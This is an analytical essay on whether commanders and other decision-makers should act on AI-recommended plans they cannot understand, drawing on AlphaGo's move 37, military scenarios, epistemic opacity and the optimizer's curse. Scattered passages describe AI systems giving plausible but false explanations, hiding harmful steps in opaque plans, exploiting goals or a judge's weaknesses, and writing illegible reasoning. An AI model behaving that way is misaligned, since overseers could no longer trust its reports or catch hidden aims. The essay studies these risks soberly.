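# Whether to act on AI plans that humans cannot understand

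## The argument for acting on plans that humans cannot understand

An AI system can recommend a plan whose merit the people in charge cannot see. A planning program might advise a general to attack where she was trained not to, or a diagnostic program might recommend a treatment for which the doctor can find no reason. Such a plan is unintelligible, or opaque, meaning that the people who must decide on it cannot work out, in the time they have, why it should succeed, even though they may understand every step. The question of whether to ever act on such plans also comes up in science and business, but much of the explicit debate concerns military command, where an opponent may act on opaque plans even if one's own side refuses to. The debate usually starts with a move in a board game.

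### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of the AlphaGo team explained that players learn from childhood to play it only on the third or fourth line. Silver recalled that players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake.

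Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the year before and was a judge at the match. *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, quotes his verdict on the move: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." The remark suggests that the experts could not give much of a reason for rejecting the move either.

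One of AlphaGo's neural networks predicted what a strong human player would do next. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that this network put the chance of an expert choosing move 37 at roughly one in 10,000. The estimate shows that the move was strange by human standards, but it doesn't measure whether the move was good.

Google's *AlphaGo* describes how DeepMind first trained the program on 30 million moves from human expert games. DeepMind then had AlphaGo play against itself repeatedly, adjusting its networks towards whatever had won. This meant AlphaGo could learn moves that human teaching ruled out, as long as they won games. Silver describes the outcome as millions of "micro discoveries" built on one another.

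The program's goal also differed slightly from a human player's. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. In Simpson's example, it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. Human players like a big lead, partly because it usually means they are winning, and moves that give up territory for a slightly safer win look wrong to them.

Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before he replied. He resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo went on to win the match four games to one. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Simpson also treats it as the move that won the game.

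This is probably too strong. DeepMind's own log of the match, Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, reports that a Korean commentator, Yoo Changhyuk, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, after his main time had run out. *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes a more technical correction from the main developer of KataGo, a later Go program stronger than AlphaGo. The developer wrote that modern programs' evaluations of the game change little around move 37, and that both players had other moves about equally good. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about a quarter before any search, so the move is close to routine for a present-day program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move.

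Even with the correction, it remains true that move 37 was sound and that nearly every human expert would have rejected it. The argument about opaque plans relies on these two facts. But if the KataGo developer is right about the alternatives, a human veto of the move would have hurt AlphaGo's position very little. The move shows that experts can misjudge a good plan, but it is weak evidence that they lose much by refusing one.

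### The commander's choice

A member of DeepMind's team placed the stones where the screen showed, so nobody at the match had to decide whether to trust move 37. Simpson moves the case to a military headquarters, where an AI system recommends courses of action and a commander adopts, modifies or rejects them. He expects many of the recommendations to match what she would have chosen or to improve on it modestly. He expects others to have what he calls "unpredictable brilliance", meaning that the plan would win even though trained officers see it as a waste of resources or a needless danger.

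His example is a system that sends a main battle tank into a town. Officers would normally send infantry on foot, because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The system may have calculated that there is almost no enemy infantry in the area, and that a tank is fast and powerful enough to dislodge the enemy from positions on the far side of town that deny the commander's forces a crucial bridge. The commander may see none of this reasoning, only an order of battle that contradicts her training.

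If she follows her own judgment, she can defend the decision by the accepted standards of her profession, but she gives up whatever decisive advantage the system's plan held. If she follows the system, she puts the objective at risk and shifts danger onto particular soldiers who would have been safer under an ordinary plan. By hypothesis, the plan runs against the principles she would normally use to assess it, so she can judge it only by how reliable the system's recommendations have been in general. Simpson adds in a note that the matter cannot be settled even in hindsight, because nobody sees how the other plan would have gone.

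It follows, I think fairly directly from Simpson's set-up, that a commander's private incentives favour refusal.

Commanders can explain a defeat to a board of inquiry more easily if they followed doctrine than if they followed a machine's plan, even one with better odds of success.

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair of US Army Cyber Command begin with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which the Union general Ulysses Grant left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory to attack the city from behind. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI systems to put commanders in Sherman's position regularly. They argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to grasp at once. Asking the system for its reasons may not help,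 they add, because it can produce a comforting story that has little to do with how it reached the plan, and nobody will have time to check the story in the middle of a battle.

As they put it, the commander must either act on recommendations that she does not fully understand or reject them and risk defeat by an adversary who uses AI. Vicksburg supports only part of this. One success cannot show how often reckless-looking plans work. Sherman also knew Grant, a human being who could have told him his reasons, and a commander with an AI system may not have these advantages.

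The argument depends partly on what the opponent does. In Simpson's version, a commander who refuses a plan she cannot understand forgoes a gain, but her own plan is as likely to succeed as it was before. In Hill and Blair's version, her own plan also becomes less likely to succeed, because the other side is acting on plans that she would have refused and will find hard to anticipate.

### The refusal rule

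The argument is against the refusal rule, under which the deciding humans reject every plan they do not understand and carry out the best plan they do understand, called the fallback plan. People who follow the rule can still use AI systems. A commander, for example, can accept any recommendation she understands, including one she would never have thought of herself.

A weaker form of the rule is common sense. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes an arrangement in which separate AI systems draft, criticise and carry out plans under human direction, and he notes in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". Rejecting a plan loses little in this arrangement, since the systems draft many plans for each task and most are discarded anyway. A good candidate for rejection may still be accepted, so it would be a stretch to count Drexler as a defender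 of the full rule.

The best case for the rule comes from the same match as move 37. In game four Lee played a brilliant 78th move, AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and Lee won. (DeepMind put the chance of a human playing Lee's move at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37, so humans find such moves too.) In game five AlphaGo's 48th move looked like a similar mistake to the American commentator Michael Redmond, though DeepMind wrote in its log that it might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game. A spectator who saw the program play something odd could not reliably tell at the time whether it was a discovery or a blunder. On a battlefield, the people who have to tell the difference also suffer the consequences if they get it wrong.

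Another worry is that an odd plan may succeed at the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues stress that the optimisation behind breakthroughs like move 37 also produces exploits, solutions that satisfy the letter of a goal but violate its spirit. They imagine a household robot that has the goal of reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. The rules of Go define winning completely, but a commander's goals include many things that nobody wrote down.

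There is also a case for the rule in fields where the person who refuses bears the risk. Simpson grants that a patient may refuse a treatment recommended by an AI system because she wants to know the basis for it, even if she must accept a worse expected outcome. He denies that commanders have this freedom, because they have a duty to reach the objective at the least risk to the people under them and to civilians.

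The obvious objection to using the refusal rule against an opponent is that it is slow. One reader of Drexler's essay doubted, for example, that his arrangement could decide fast enough to defeat a hostile AI system. Another replied that AI models could do the evaluating, with no human in each decision. That answers the objection to Drexler's arrangement, but someone who holds the refusal rule can't give the same answer, because the rule requires human understanding every time.

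### The premises

Neither Simpson nor Hill and Blair set their case out in numbered steps. Between them they rely on something like the following.

1. AI systems find plans better than any that a human would choose.
2. Humans cannot understand some of the best of these plans in the time available.
3. An opponent who trusts its own AI systems will use such plans.
4. People can establish the reliability of such plans well enough without understanding them.
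5. Neither the need to keep control of AI systems nor the need to hold someone responsible forbids acting on such plans.

Therefore the refusal rule is mistaken.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The rule covers every unintelligible plan, so it fails if people ought to act on even one class of such plans. Someone who accepts the argument can still refuse most of what an AI system proposes. The premise about the opponent is not strictly necessary, because the other four still imply that refusal sometimes means giving up a better plan with no benefit in return. Adding that premise implies that refusal may also mean losing the war.

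Hill and Blair state as a principle that AI plans are superior in "certain complex domains", but their evidence is largely from games. A defender of refusal can reply that war has no fixed rules and no complete record of past play. Simpson describes a series of simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0 against human-controlled jets. The AI relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid to human pilots because of the danger of collision. Simpson leaves open how well the simulation predicts real air combat.

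Participants in the LessWrong discussion of move 37 disagree about whether people can understand the best plans. The person who started the discussion suspects that people can understand most strategies found by AI once they are properly explained, in which case people would lose little by demanding explanations. The KataGo developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words, because it depends on a feel for which positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports that professionals now train by copying AI moves as closely as they can, and quotes a Go professor who says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind those moves.

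Few people would deny that an opponent who trusts its AI systems will use their plans. People disagree about whether this will help the opponent. Its systems make mistakes too, and an army that follows every strange recommendation may lose as a result.

The sharpest dispute is about reliability. Simpson points out that a commander will have trained with the system and will know its record, but adds that some need for trust remains because training does not include the actual enemy, who adapts once the fighting starts. Hill and Blair would have several independently developed AI systems check one another's plans. Those who argue against acting on plans humans cannot understand doubt that a record or a cross-check can replace understanding when the case is new and the stakes are high.

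Defenders of refusal also reject the premise about control and responsibility. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its users did not intend, could most easily hide a harmful step in a plan that nobody understands, and if the plan ends in disaster, it is unclear who should answer for it. Simpson responds to the worry about responsibility by assigning most of the responsibility to the institutions that approve the system rather than to the commander. He concludes that commanders have a duty to follow the system's recommendations insofar as these serve the objective better and at less risk, and their military knows this. A defender of refusal can accept this conditional duty and still deny that any military is in a position to know that the recommendations are better and less risky.

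## What makes a plan unintelligible

What the refusal rule forbids depends on what counts as understanding a plan. An AI system whose workings nobody can follow is easy to confuse with a plan whose merit nobody can see, but either can occur without the other.

### Opaque models and opaque plans

An opaque model is an AI system whose internal workings people cannot follow. Most advanced AI systems are opaque because they are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a network is well understood. Students in a first course on machine learning often have to write part of it themselves. But the trained network is opaque, because nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour.

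An opaque model can still produce plans that people understand. OpenAI Five was a neural-network system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight with limited information about each other. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes William Lee, a leading player who lost to the system. Lee said that when he saw it make a play, "it clicks in my head", and he wondered why human teams were not doing the same. He said players had largely started to copy its style. Lee understood the plays from his knowledge of Dota, without needing to know anything about the system's weights.

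Programmers have built complete databases of chess endgames, the positions in which only a few pieces remain. A program builds one by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards. It finds the positions from which one side can give checkmate on the next move, then the positions in which the other side cannot prevent this, and so on, until it has found every position that either side can win by force. All the others are draws. Anyone can check an entry by comparing it with the entries for the positions one move later.

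In 1991 Lewis Stiller used this method on endings with six pieces, counting the kings. One was rook and knight against two knights, which players had thought was generally a draw. The side with the rook wins about 78% of the positions. In the longest of these wins, White begins with a quiet king move and needs 262 moves to give checkmate against the best defence. Although the program is simple, this plan is unintelligible, because even a grandmaster can follow each move and have little more idea than a beginner why most of them help.

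Andrulis and colleagues complained in 2020 that most methods for explaining AI systems explained the model, for example by building a simpler model that gives similar answers. They doubted that a superhuman strategy could be simplified this way without being lost. An expert deciding whether to use a strategy needs it explained in the terms of her field, including, for example, what the opponent is expected to do and what would change if he did something else.

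### Epistemic opacity

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with bringing epistemic opacity into philosophy. He was writing about computer simulations, in which people cannot inspect most of the steps between the starting state and the result.

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. He calls it essentially epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) suggests that an element is relevant if someone can cite it to explain the output or some other part of the process. It also notes that Humphreys means a practical impossibility, which depends on a person's limited time, money and computing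 power.

Aspirin is an example of the weaker kind of opacity. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. Medical students can now learn a mechanism that no doctor understood in 1950.

The chess database is an example of the stronger kind. It covers nearly 3.8 trillion positions with six pieces, and examining them at one per second would take a person about 120,000 years. By Humphreys's definition the computation is essentially opaque, even though its method is simple and anyone can check any single entry. Most large computations are also essentially opaque, including the ones behind weather forecasts. Humphreys thinks computers are now better authorities than people in a growing number of scientific fields. He asks how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, and he does not conclude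 that they should ignore the results.

Other philosophers have adjusted the definition. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defines opacity in terms of the steps of a process's justification instead of the relevant elements of the process. A process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all of those steps. This is closer to what a decision-maker needs, since she wants grounds for relying on a result and may not care how the machine produced it. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that both definitions are too narrow to capture what people mean when they call simulations opaque.

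Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a similar distinction between systems that are opaque in practice and systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but it has too many connections to examine, or if its developers retrain it before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if no user or developer is in a position to understand it. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. One of their reasons for opacity in principle is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, but that seems closer to a temporary gap in knowledge, like not knowing how aspirin worked in 1950, than to a permanent limit.

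A commander may not understand an AI's plan because of what she doesn't yet know, or because no human could understand it. The difference doesn't help her if she must decide tonight, but it affects how her army should prepare. Training, staff and time can reduce the first problem but can't remove the second.

### Four kinds of unintelligible plan

Humphreys's definitions are about processes. Plans can be unintelligible in at least four ways, and a single plan may combine several of them.

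Sometimes people understand a plan's steps but not how they serve the goal. In the Vicksburg campaign, Sherman knew what Grant wanted the army to do but could not see why it would work. Hill and Blair explain that this was because the military thinking of the time called for secure supply lines, a safe base and concentrated forces, and Grant's plan went against all three. Move 37 was also a plan of this kind, since everyone could see where the stone was. A few sentences may be enough to explain such a plan, although the chess ending suggests that a short explanation does not always exist.

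Other plans are too long to read in time. Suppose an AI system draws up a schedule for moving a division overnight, with ten thousand lines that each give a vehicle, a road and a departure time. Each line is easy to understand, and the staff could check the whole schedule in a week, but they have only an hour. They can't learn from a sample of the lines whether two columns will meet at the same bridge.

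A plan may also use concepts that the reader lacks. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results on a huge pile of tape. Weinberg asked how anyone would find properties like turbulence or temperature in it. Someone who had never heard of turbulence could read all the tape and still not see why a plan involved waiting for the water to settle. Neural networks may put people in this position. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a 2017 paper by Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado, who observe that some representations in computers have features that no familiar words describe. They ask whether people could ever know what some of these representations mean. Chess grandmasters have learned a few concepts from a program, so people can sometimes learn the concepts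 they lack.

Finally, a plan may come with a plausible explanation that is not the real reason for it. Hill and Blair compare this to a parent who explains the arrival of presents with a story about Santa Claus. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives an example from programming. Two versions of a file conflict, and an AI agent reports that it resolved the conflict by keeping the newer one. The report may accurately describe a sensible choice, perhaps made because the older version relied on a part of the program that no longer exists. But the agent may instead have written it because such reports tend to head off further questions, and nobody can tell which from the report alone.

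A false explanation is harder to notice than the other problems because it removes the feeling of confusion. The officer with ten thousand lines knows she hasn't read them, and Sherman knew he was baffled. Someone who believes a false explanation thinks she understands the plan, so the refusal rule gives her no reason to reject it.

Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso also reports that Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. These experiments used fairly small tasks, whereas a commander has a staff who can question an explanation but may have much less time.

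"The real reason" for a plan can mean either what led the system to choose it or what would make it work. A chess teacher might find a good explanation of why a database move wins, even though the program found the move by exhaustive search. That kind of explanation is enough if the only worry is whether a plan will succeed. But if the system may be misaligned, people also want to know what led it to choose the plan, since a plan can have a sound justification and still serve a hidden aim.

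### Understanding, explanation, prediction and verification

Understanding a plan means knowing why it should succeed, well enough to tell when it would stop being a good idea. An explanation is a statement of why something is so, and a person can hear one and still not understand. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, for instance that the plan will work. Verification means establishing that a plan will work or meets stated conditions, whether or not anyone knows why.

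The chess database lets a player verify a plan and predict its outcome without understanding it. It covers every possible defence, so she can be sure that the king move wins. In a sense it also contains a full explanation, which is that every Black reply leads to another position that White wins. But nobody can hold all those branches in mind, and they would not help her if one piece stood on a different square and the database had no entry for that position.

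Verification is also only as good as the conditions people specify. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stiller's ending has no pawns, and White captures nothing for more than two hundred moves, so in a tournament Black could claim a draw long before checkmate. The database lists the position as a win, which is correct only for chess without the fifty-move rule.

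Lithium is a weaker case. Doctors have used it to treat bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and trials show that it makes relapse less likely. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms but still disagree about how it works. From the trials, a doctor can predict that her patients will do better on average, but she can't be sure that lithium will help a particular patient. She can also test a patient's blood to keep the dose below the toxic level without knowing how the drug works.

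An AI system's military record is more like the evidence for lithium than like the chess database, because it can only support an estimate of how likely a plan is to work, and only in situations like those in the record. It is probably weaker than the evidence for lithium, because an enemy, unlike bipolar disorder, can change its behaviour to defeat the plan.

People can also understand a plan that nobody has verified. A plan to take a bridge at dawn because the guards will be asleep is intelligible, but it fails if the guards are awake. The refusal rule does not protect against mistakes like this, which human planners often make.

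In other cases someone can check a recommendation without understanding the system behind it. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard can see on the video that the person has no weapon, even if nobody can explain why the system made the mistake. This is easier to check than whether a campaign will succeed, because the guard can see the answer directly.

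### Whose understanding counts

A commander may not understand a plan that is clear to her logistics officer. If only the commander's own understanding counts, a rule against acting on unintelligible plans would forbid much of what large organisations do, since their leaders often rely on work they cannot check themselves, such as the mathematics behind a weather forecast.

If a plan counts as intelligible when an expert understands it, the commander relies on the expert's word. She does not know why the plan should succeed, but she trusts someone who does. This may resemble trusting a machine with a good record, but one difference is that the expert can tell her, in terms she understands, what the plan depends on, and she can ask another expert whether he is right.

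Lumbroso describes relying on AI agents as experts to build a mobile app when he did not know the programming language or the technical design. He could test whether the app did what he wanted. He could also read and dispute the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but only someone with technical knowledge could verify those reasons.

An institution can understand a plan collectively, with each member understanding only part of it. Humphreys notes that scientists already divide up work this way, but he says that computational opacity has a different source, because no group of people can reproduce the computation either. Dividing up the work also means that the fuel officer and the engineers may each approve their part of the overnight schedule while nobody sees that the parts do not fit together. It seems reasonable to say that an institution understands a plan only if at least one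 person in it can explain why the parts should work together.

### Comprehension and approval

An organisation that requires people to understand an AI's plans also needs a way to tell whether they do. Lumbroso argues that demands for "human oversight" of AI are vague on this point. Some kinds of oversight require the supervisor to understand what an AI agent did, while others require her only to approve or reject it, which she can do without understanding anything. His example is a coding agent that asks permission to run a command when the user cannot realistically assess the consequences in the time available.

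Lumbroso objects to approving something whose grounds nobody could recover afterwards. He accepts approval in general, since even a one-word approval can follow careful thought. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval the person would have given whatever the content.

Lumbroso uses felony sentencing in Virginia as an example of oversight without recorded reasons. For some nonviolent offenders, judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison, which they could follow or ignore without giving a reason. Lumbroso cites an econometric study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. A human decided every case, but the pattern was visible only in the statistics. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study cannot show whether requiring reasons would have narrowed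 the gap.

He proposes recording, with every important decision, the condition that would have reversed it. In one of his examples, an AI system recommends a method of keeping users logged in to an app. According to the record, the choice would reverse if a security review required the ability to cut off access at the next request. A second reader, who has only the record, predicts what the system would choose if some fact were different. Someone then gives the system the original task with that fact changed and compares its choice with the prediction.

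Lumbroso has not yet run this test on any case, and he presents his paper as a position paper by one practitioner. People may not fill in such records well. When Lumbroso audited ten conditions written under his own scheme, all ten gave the cost of changing course instead of the reasons that would justify it. Even a successful test would show only that the record predicts the system's choices, not that the plan is good.

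Even so, the proposal suggests a useful check on a commander who says she understands a plan, which is to ask what would make her reject it. In Simpson's example of the tank sent into a town, she should be able to say that she would refuse if scouts found enemy infantry in the streets. If she can't name any such condition, it's hard to tell whether she has judged the plan or merely approved it. If the explanation she was given is false, she might name the wrong condition, but her staff could at least investigate that condition.

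### What the refusal rule forbids

The refusal rule is about plans, so its results seem backwards if understanding a plan means following the internal workings of the system that produced it. The rule would then forbid acting on almost anything a neural network recommends, including plays that Dota professionals understood well enough to copy, but it would permit the 262-move chess win because the program that produced it is simple.

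A looser version requires only that the decider have some reason to expect success. A doctor can expect lithium to work because it worked in trials, and a commander can expect a plan to work because the system's last fifty plans did. If such reasons count, the rule forbids very little, since anyone tempted to follow a system with a good record has such a reason. Defenders of refusal therefore have to insist on a reason that concerns the plan itself. Applied strictly, this would stop doctors from prescribing lithium. Defenders can correctly reply that controlled trials are much better evidence than a military system's record, but they would then be allowing lithium because of the quality of the evidence, not because doctors understand how it works.

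Someone could also accept verification in place of understanding. This would permit the chess win, at least in a game without the fifty-move rule, but it is a different rule, which rejects plans that nobody has verified.

The most defensible version requires that the person deciding, or someone she can question in time, be able to explain why this plan should succeed without citing the system's track record. It still forbids the chess win, no matter how certain the win is. People can apply it only by judging whether they understand the plan, so it will also allow a bad plan when a false explanation has convinced them all.

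## Whether the best plans are the hardest to understand

People lose little by refusing plans that nobody can explain if they can nearly always find a plan they understand that is about as good. That condition conflicts with the first two premises of the argument against refusal, which are that AI systems find better plans than humans would choose and that humans cannot understand some of the best ones in time.

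### Creativity and comprehensibility

Hill and Blair combine the two premises into a general principle that the creativity of an AI system's strategic judgment is "inversely proportional to its immediate comprehensibility". They argue that people rely on learned and inborn rules of thumb, while training can give an AI system rules that perform well but that people can't interpret. Commanders expect explanations to use familiar principles, historical analogies and clear causes, but a plan that an AI system finds with its own rules may not have such an explanation. Besides move 37, Hill and Blair cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found "unimaginably unusual".

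Creativity and comprehensibility have no units, so "inversely proportional" can only be a figure of speech. The principle is also partly true by definition, because Hill and Blair pair creativity with "non-obviousness", and a non-obvious plan is more or less one that people don't grasp at once. The argument against refusal depends on a claim about value, which is that some of the plans most likely to win are ones people can't understand. Strangeness alone doesn't make a plan valuable, since most plans chosen at random would also look strange.

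Simpson expects the largest military advantage to come from AI recommendations that look wasteful or dangerous, because they can exploit mistakes in how the enemy has placed its forces. But some of his examples have a simpler explanation. Libratus, a program that beats humans at poker, makes types of bets that people generally consider poor, but they work because it judges the odds more precisely. The AI pilot in the simulated dogfights fired head-on, which humans find extremely hard because they have a split second to aim while avoiding a crash. Anyone can understand why this is a good tactic for a pilot who can do it. The AI's advantage here is largely in carrying out the plan, so people who reject plans they can't understand could still benefit from it.

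A more general argument for the two premises is based on search. Suppose an AI system can consider every plan that people understand and many others. The best plan it can consider must have at least as much true value as the best plan people understand, because the system can consider that plan too.

This is certainly true, but the best plan overall may be no better than the best plan people can understand, in which case they lose nothing by keeping to plans they understand. The argument is also about the plan that is truly best. Nobody knows the true values of plans in advance, so people have to choose from estimates, and the plan with the highest estimate may not be the best one.

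### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the "optimizer's curse", a problem with choosing whichever plan has the highest estimated value. A plan can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the estimate is too high, and usually both are partly true. So people who choose this way will on average be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average across all the plans. The disappointment grows with the number of plans and the size of the errors.

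A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of plans are worth between −1 and 1. A judge estimates each plan's value with some random error and chooses the plan with the highest estimate. The noise, s, is the standard deviation of that error.

The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), which is larger than 1 because they include the errors. Let m be how far the largest of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 lies above the mean, on average. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The highest of n estimates therefore averages m√(1 + s²). A plan's true value is on average its estimate divided by 1 + s², so the chosen plan is worth m/√(1 + s²) on average.

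The table compares a small search among legible plans, which people can easily follow and check, with a much wider search in which most plans are opaque.

| Plans searched | Noise | Estimate of the chosen plan | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all legible | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000, mostly opaque | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000, mostly opaque | 3 | 10.25 | 1.025 |

If the judge evaluates opaque plans as accurately as legible ones, the wider search roughly doubles the value of the chosen plan. If opaque plans are three times as hard to judge, the wider search does slightly worse than the small one, although its winner looks almost five times as good. The two searches do equally well when the noise on the opaque plans is about 2.8.

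Searching through more plans is a poor way to make up for judging them badly. When the noise in those judgments is 3, the best-looking of a million plans has a true value of only about 1.54, which is less than that of the best-looking of a thousand plans when the noise is 1.

Smith and Winkler recommend discounting each estimate according to how unreliable it is. In the example, the judge should halve the estimates with noise of 1 and divide those with noise of 3 by ten. If she discounts correctly, having more plans to choose from cannot hurt her on average, because she will choose an opaque plan only if it still looks better after the discount. So the curse does not justify refusing every opaque plan. But to discount correctly, she has to know how noisy the estimates are. If she thinks the noise is 1 when it is really 3, she will expect the winning plan to be worth about 5 and get about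 1.

The model assumes that opaque plans are as good on average as legible ones. This may be too generous, since many plans that look senseless really are senseless. The model also assumes that the errors are random. An AI system that searches for plans that score well may find ones that exploit the judge's particular weaknesses, which could make the errors much worse than random ones.

### Radio chips that engineers cannot explain

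Wireless chips are a case outside games where people can judge opaque designs well. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used AI to design antennas, filters, resonators and other parts of such chips. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes a neural network that predicted how a given layout would pass and radiate signals, and an evolutionary algorithm that generated variations and tested each one. The researchers built a handful of the designs, and these worked.

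Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the AI took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks, and that it used an approach a human designer would have been highly unlikely to think of. It also reports that the designs were more efficient, while The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* says only that they were "often" more efficient than existing chips. The Engineer quotes the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, who said of the randomly shaped structures: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

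This supports both premises in a field with practical uses. The AI system found designs that engineers would have missed and could not explain afterwards. The engineers still had good reason to use the designs, because they could build a chip and measure what it did. They could also check a layout against well-established physics before building anything. Because of these checks, the noise was low in the sense used in the worked example.

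Other engineers have used a similar method on metasurfaces, thin patterned sheets that control radio waves. In *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface*, a trained network scored each candidate quickly enough to make a wide search practical, and the researchers then built three devices. Funders support this work despite the lack of explanations. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million government and industry project, led by Sengupta, that aims to automate more of this design work.

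A general can't try five versions of a campaign and keep the one that works. She can run simulations, but no one has equations for enemy behaviour as reliable as the ones for radio waves. The chips show that an unintelligible plan can be better than any plan people would have found, but confirming this takes a lot of testing.

### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the common belief that accurate AI models have to be hard to understand. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found that three short rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people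 aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest.

Rudin also has a general reason for expecting results like this. On many problems, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Her case is strongest for data that consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of convictions.

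Rudin's argument is weaker for plans. Nobody can predict new arrests very well, so a complicated model has little room to do better than three rules. Her argument also concerns opaque models, while the refusal rule concerns opaque plans. An interpretable model might still recommend a plan that nobody understands, as the simple program behind the 262-move chess win did. Researchers have tried building systems that learn by trial and error but follow simple decision rules that people can read. Andrulis and colleagues noted in 2020 that these rules predicted poorly. Good readable strategies may still exist despite these early results, but Rudin's court example can't show that they do.

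Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer. Much of this training rewards only a correct final answer, so nothing directly stops the notes from becoming unreadable. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 language models, ten of them reasoning models, on difficult science questions. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes filled their notes with nonsense phrases and stray foreign words before giving a readable answer.

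Jose then tested whether the unreadable parts were useful. He cut off the notes of one model, QwQ, where they became unreadable and made it answer from what was left. It gave 36% more wrong answers. This result may exaggerate how useful the unreadable text was, because the cut also removed all the later reasoning.

His other test bears more directly on whether better thinking is harder to read. He had QwQ answer every question 100 times and compared the readable attempts with the unreadable ones. If unreadable reasoning were a more powerful way to think, it should have led to correct answers more often. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. Jose concludes that unreadable reasoning is probably no more effective than ordinary language, and that training models to write legibly might therefore reduce their performance only slightly.

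*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) analyses 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models working on maths, science and logic problems. The researchers gave two much weaker models progressively longer opening portions of each chain and recorded how often this led them to the right answer. More accurate models tended to write chains that helped the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and helpfulness.

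With only 12 models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, was near the bottom for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2, one of the three most accurate, came first. Long, repetitive chains tended to help more than short ones, so some strong models may be less helpful partly because they skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Experts often make the same mistake with beginners, but a beginner can ask for the missing steps. The readers in this study were also language models, and people may need different help.

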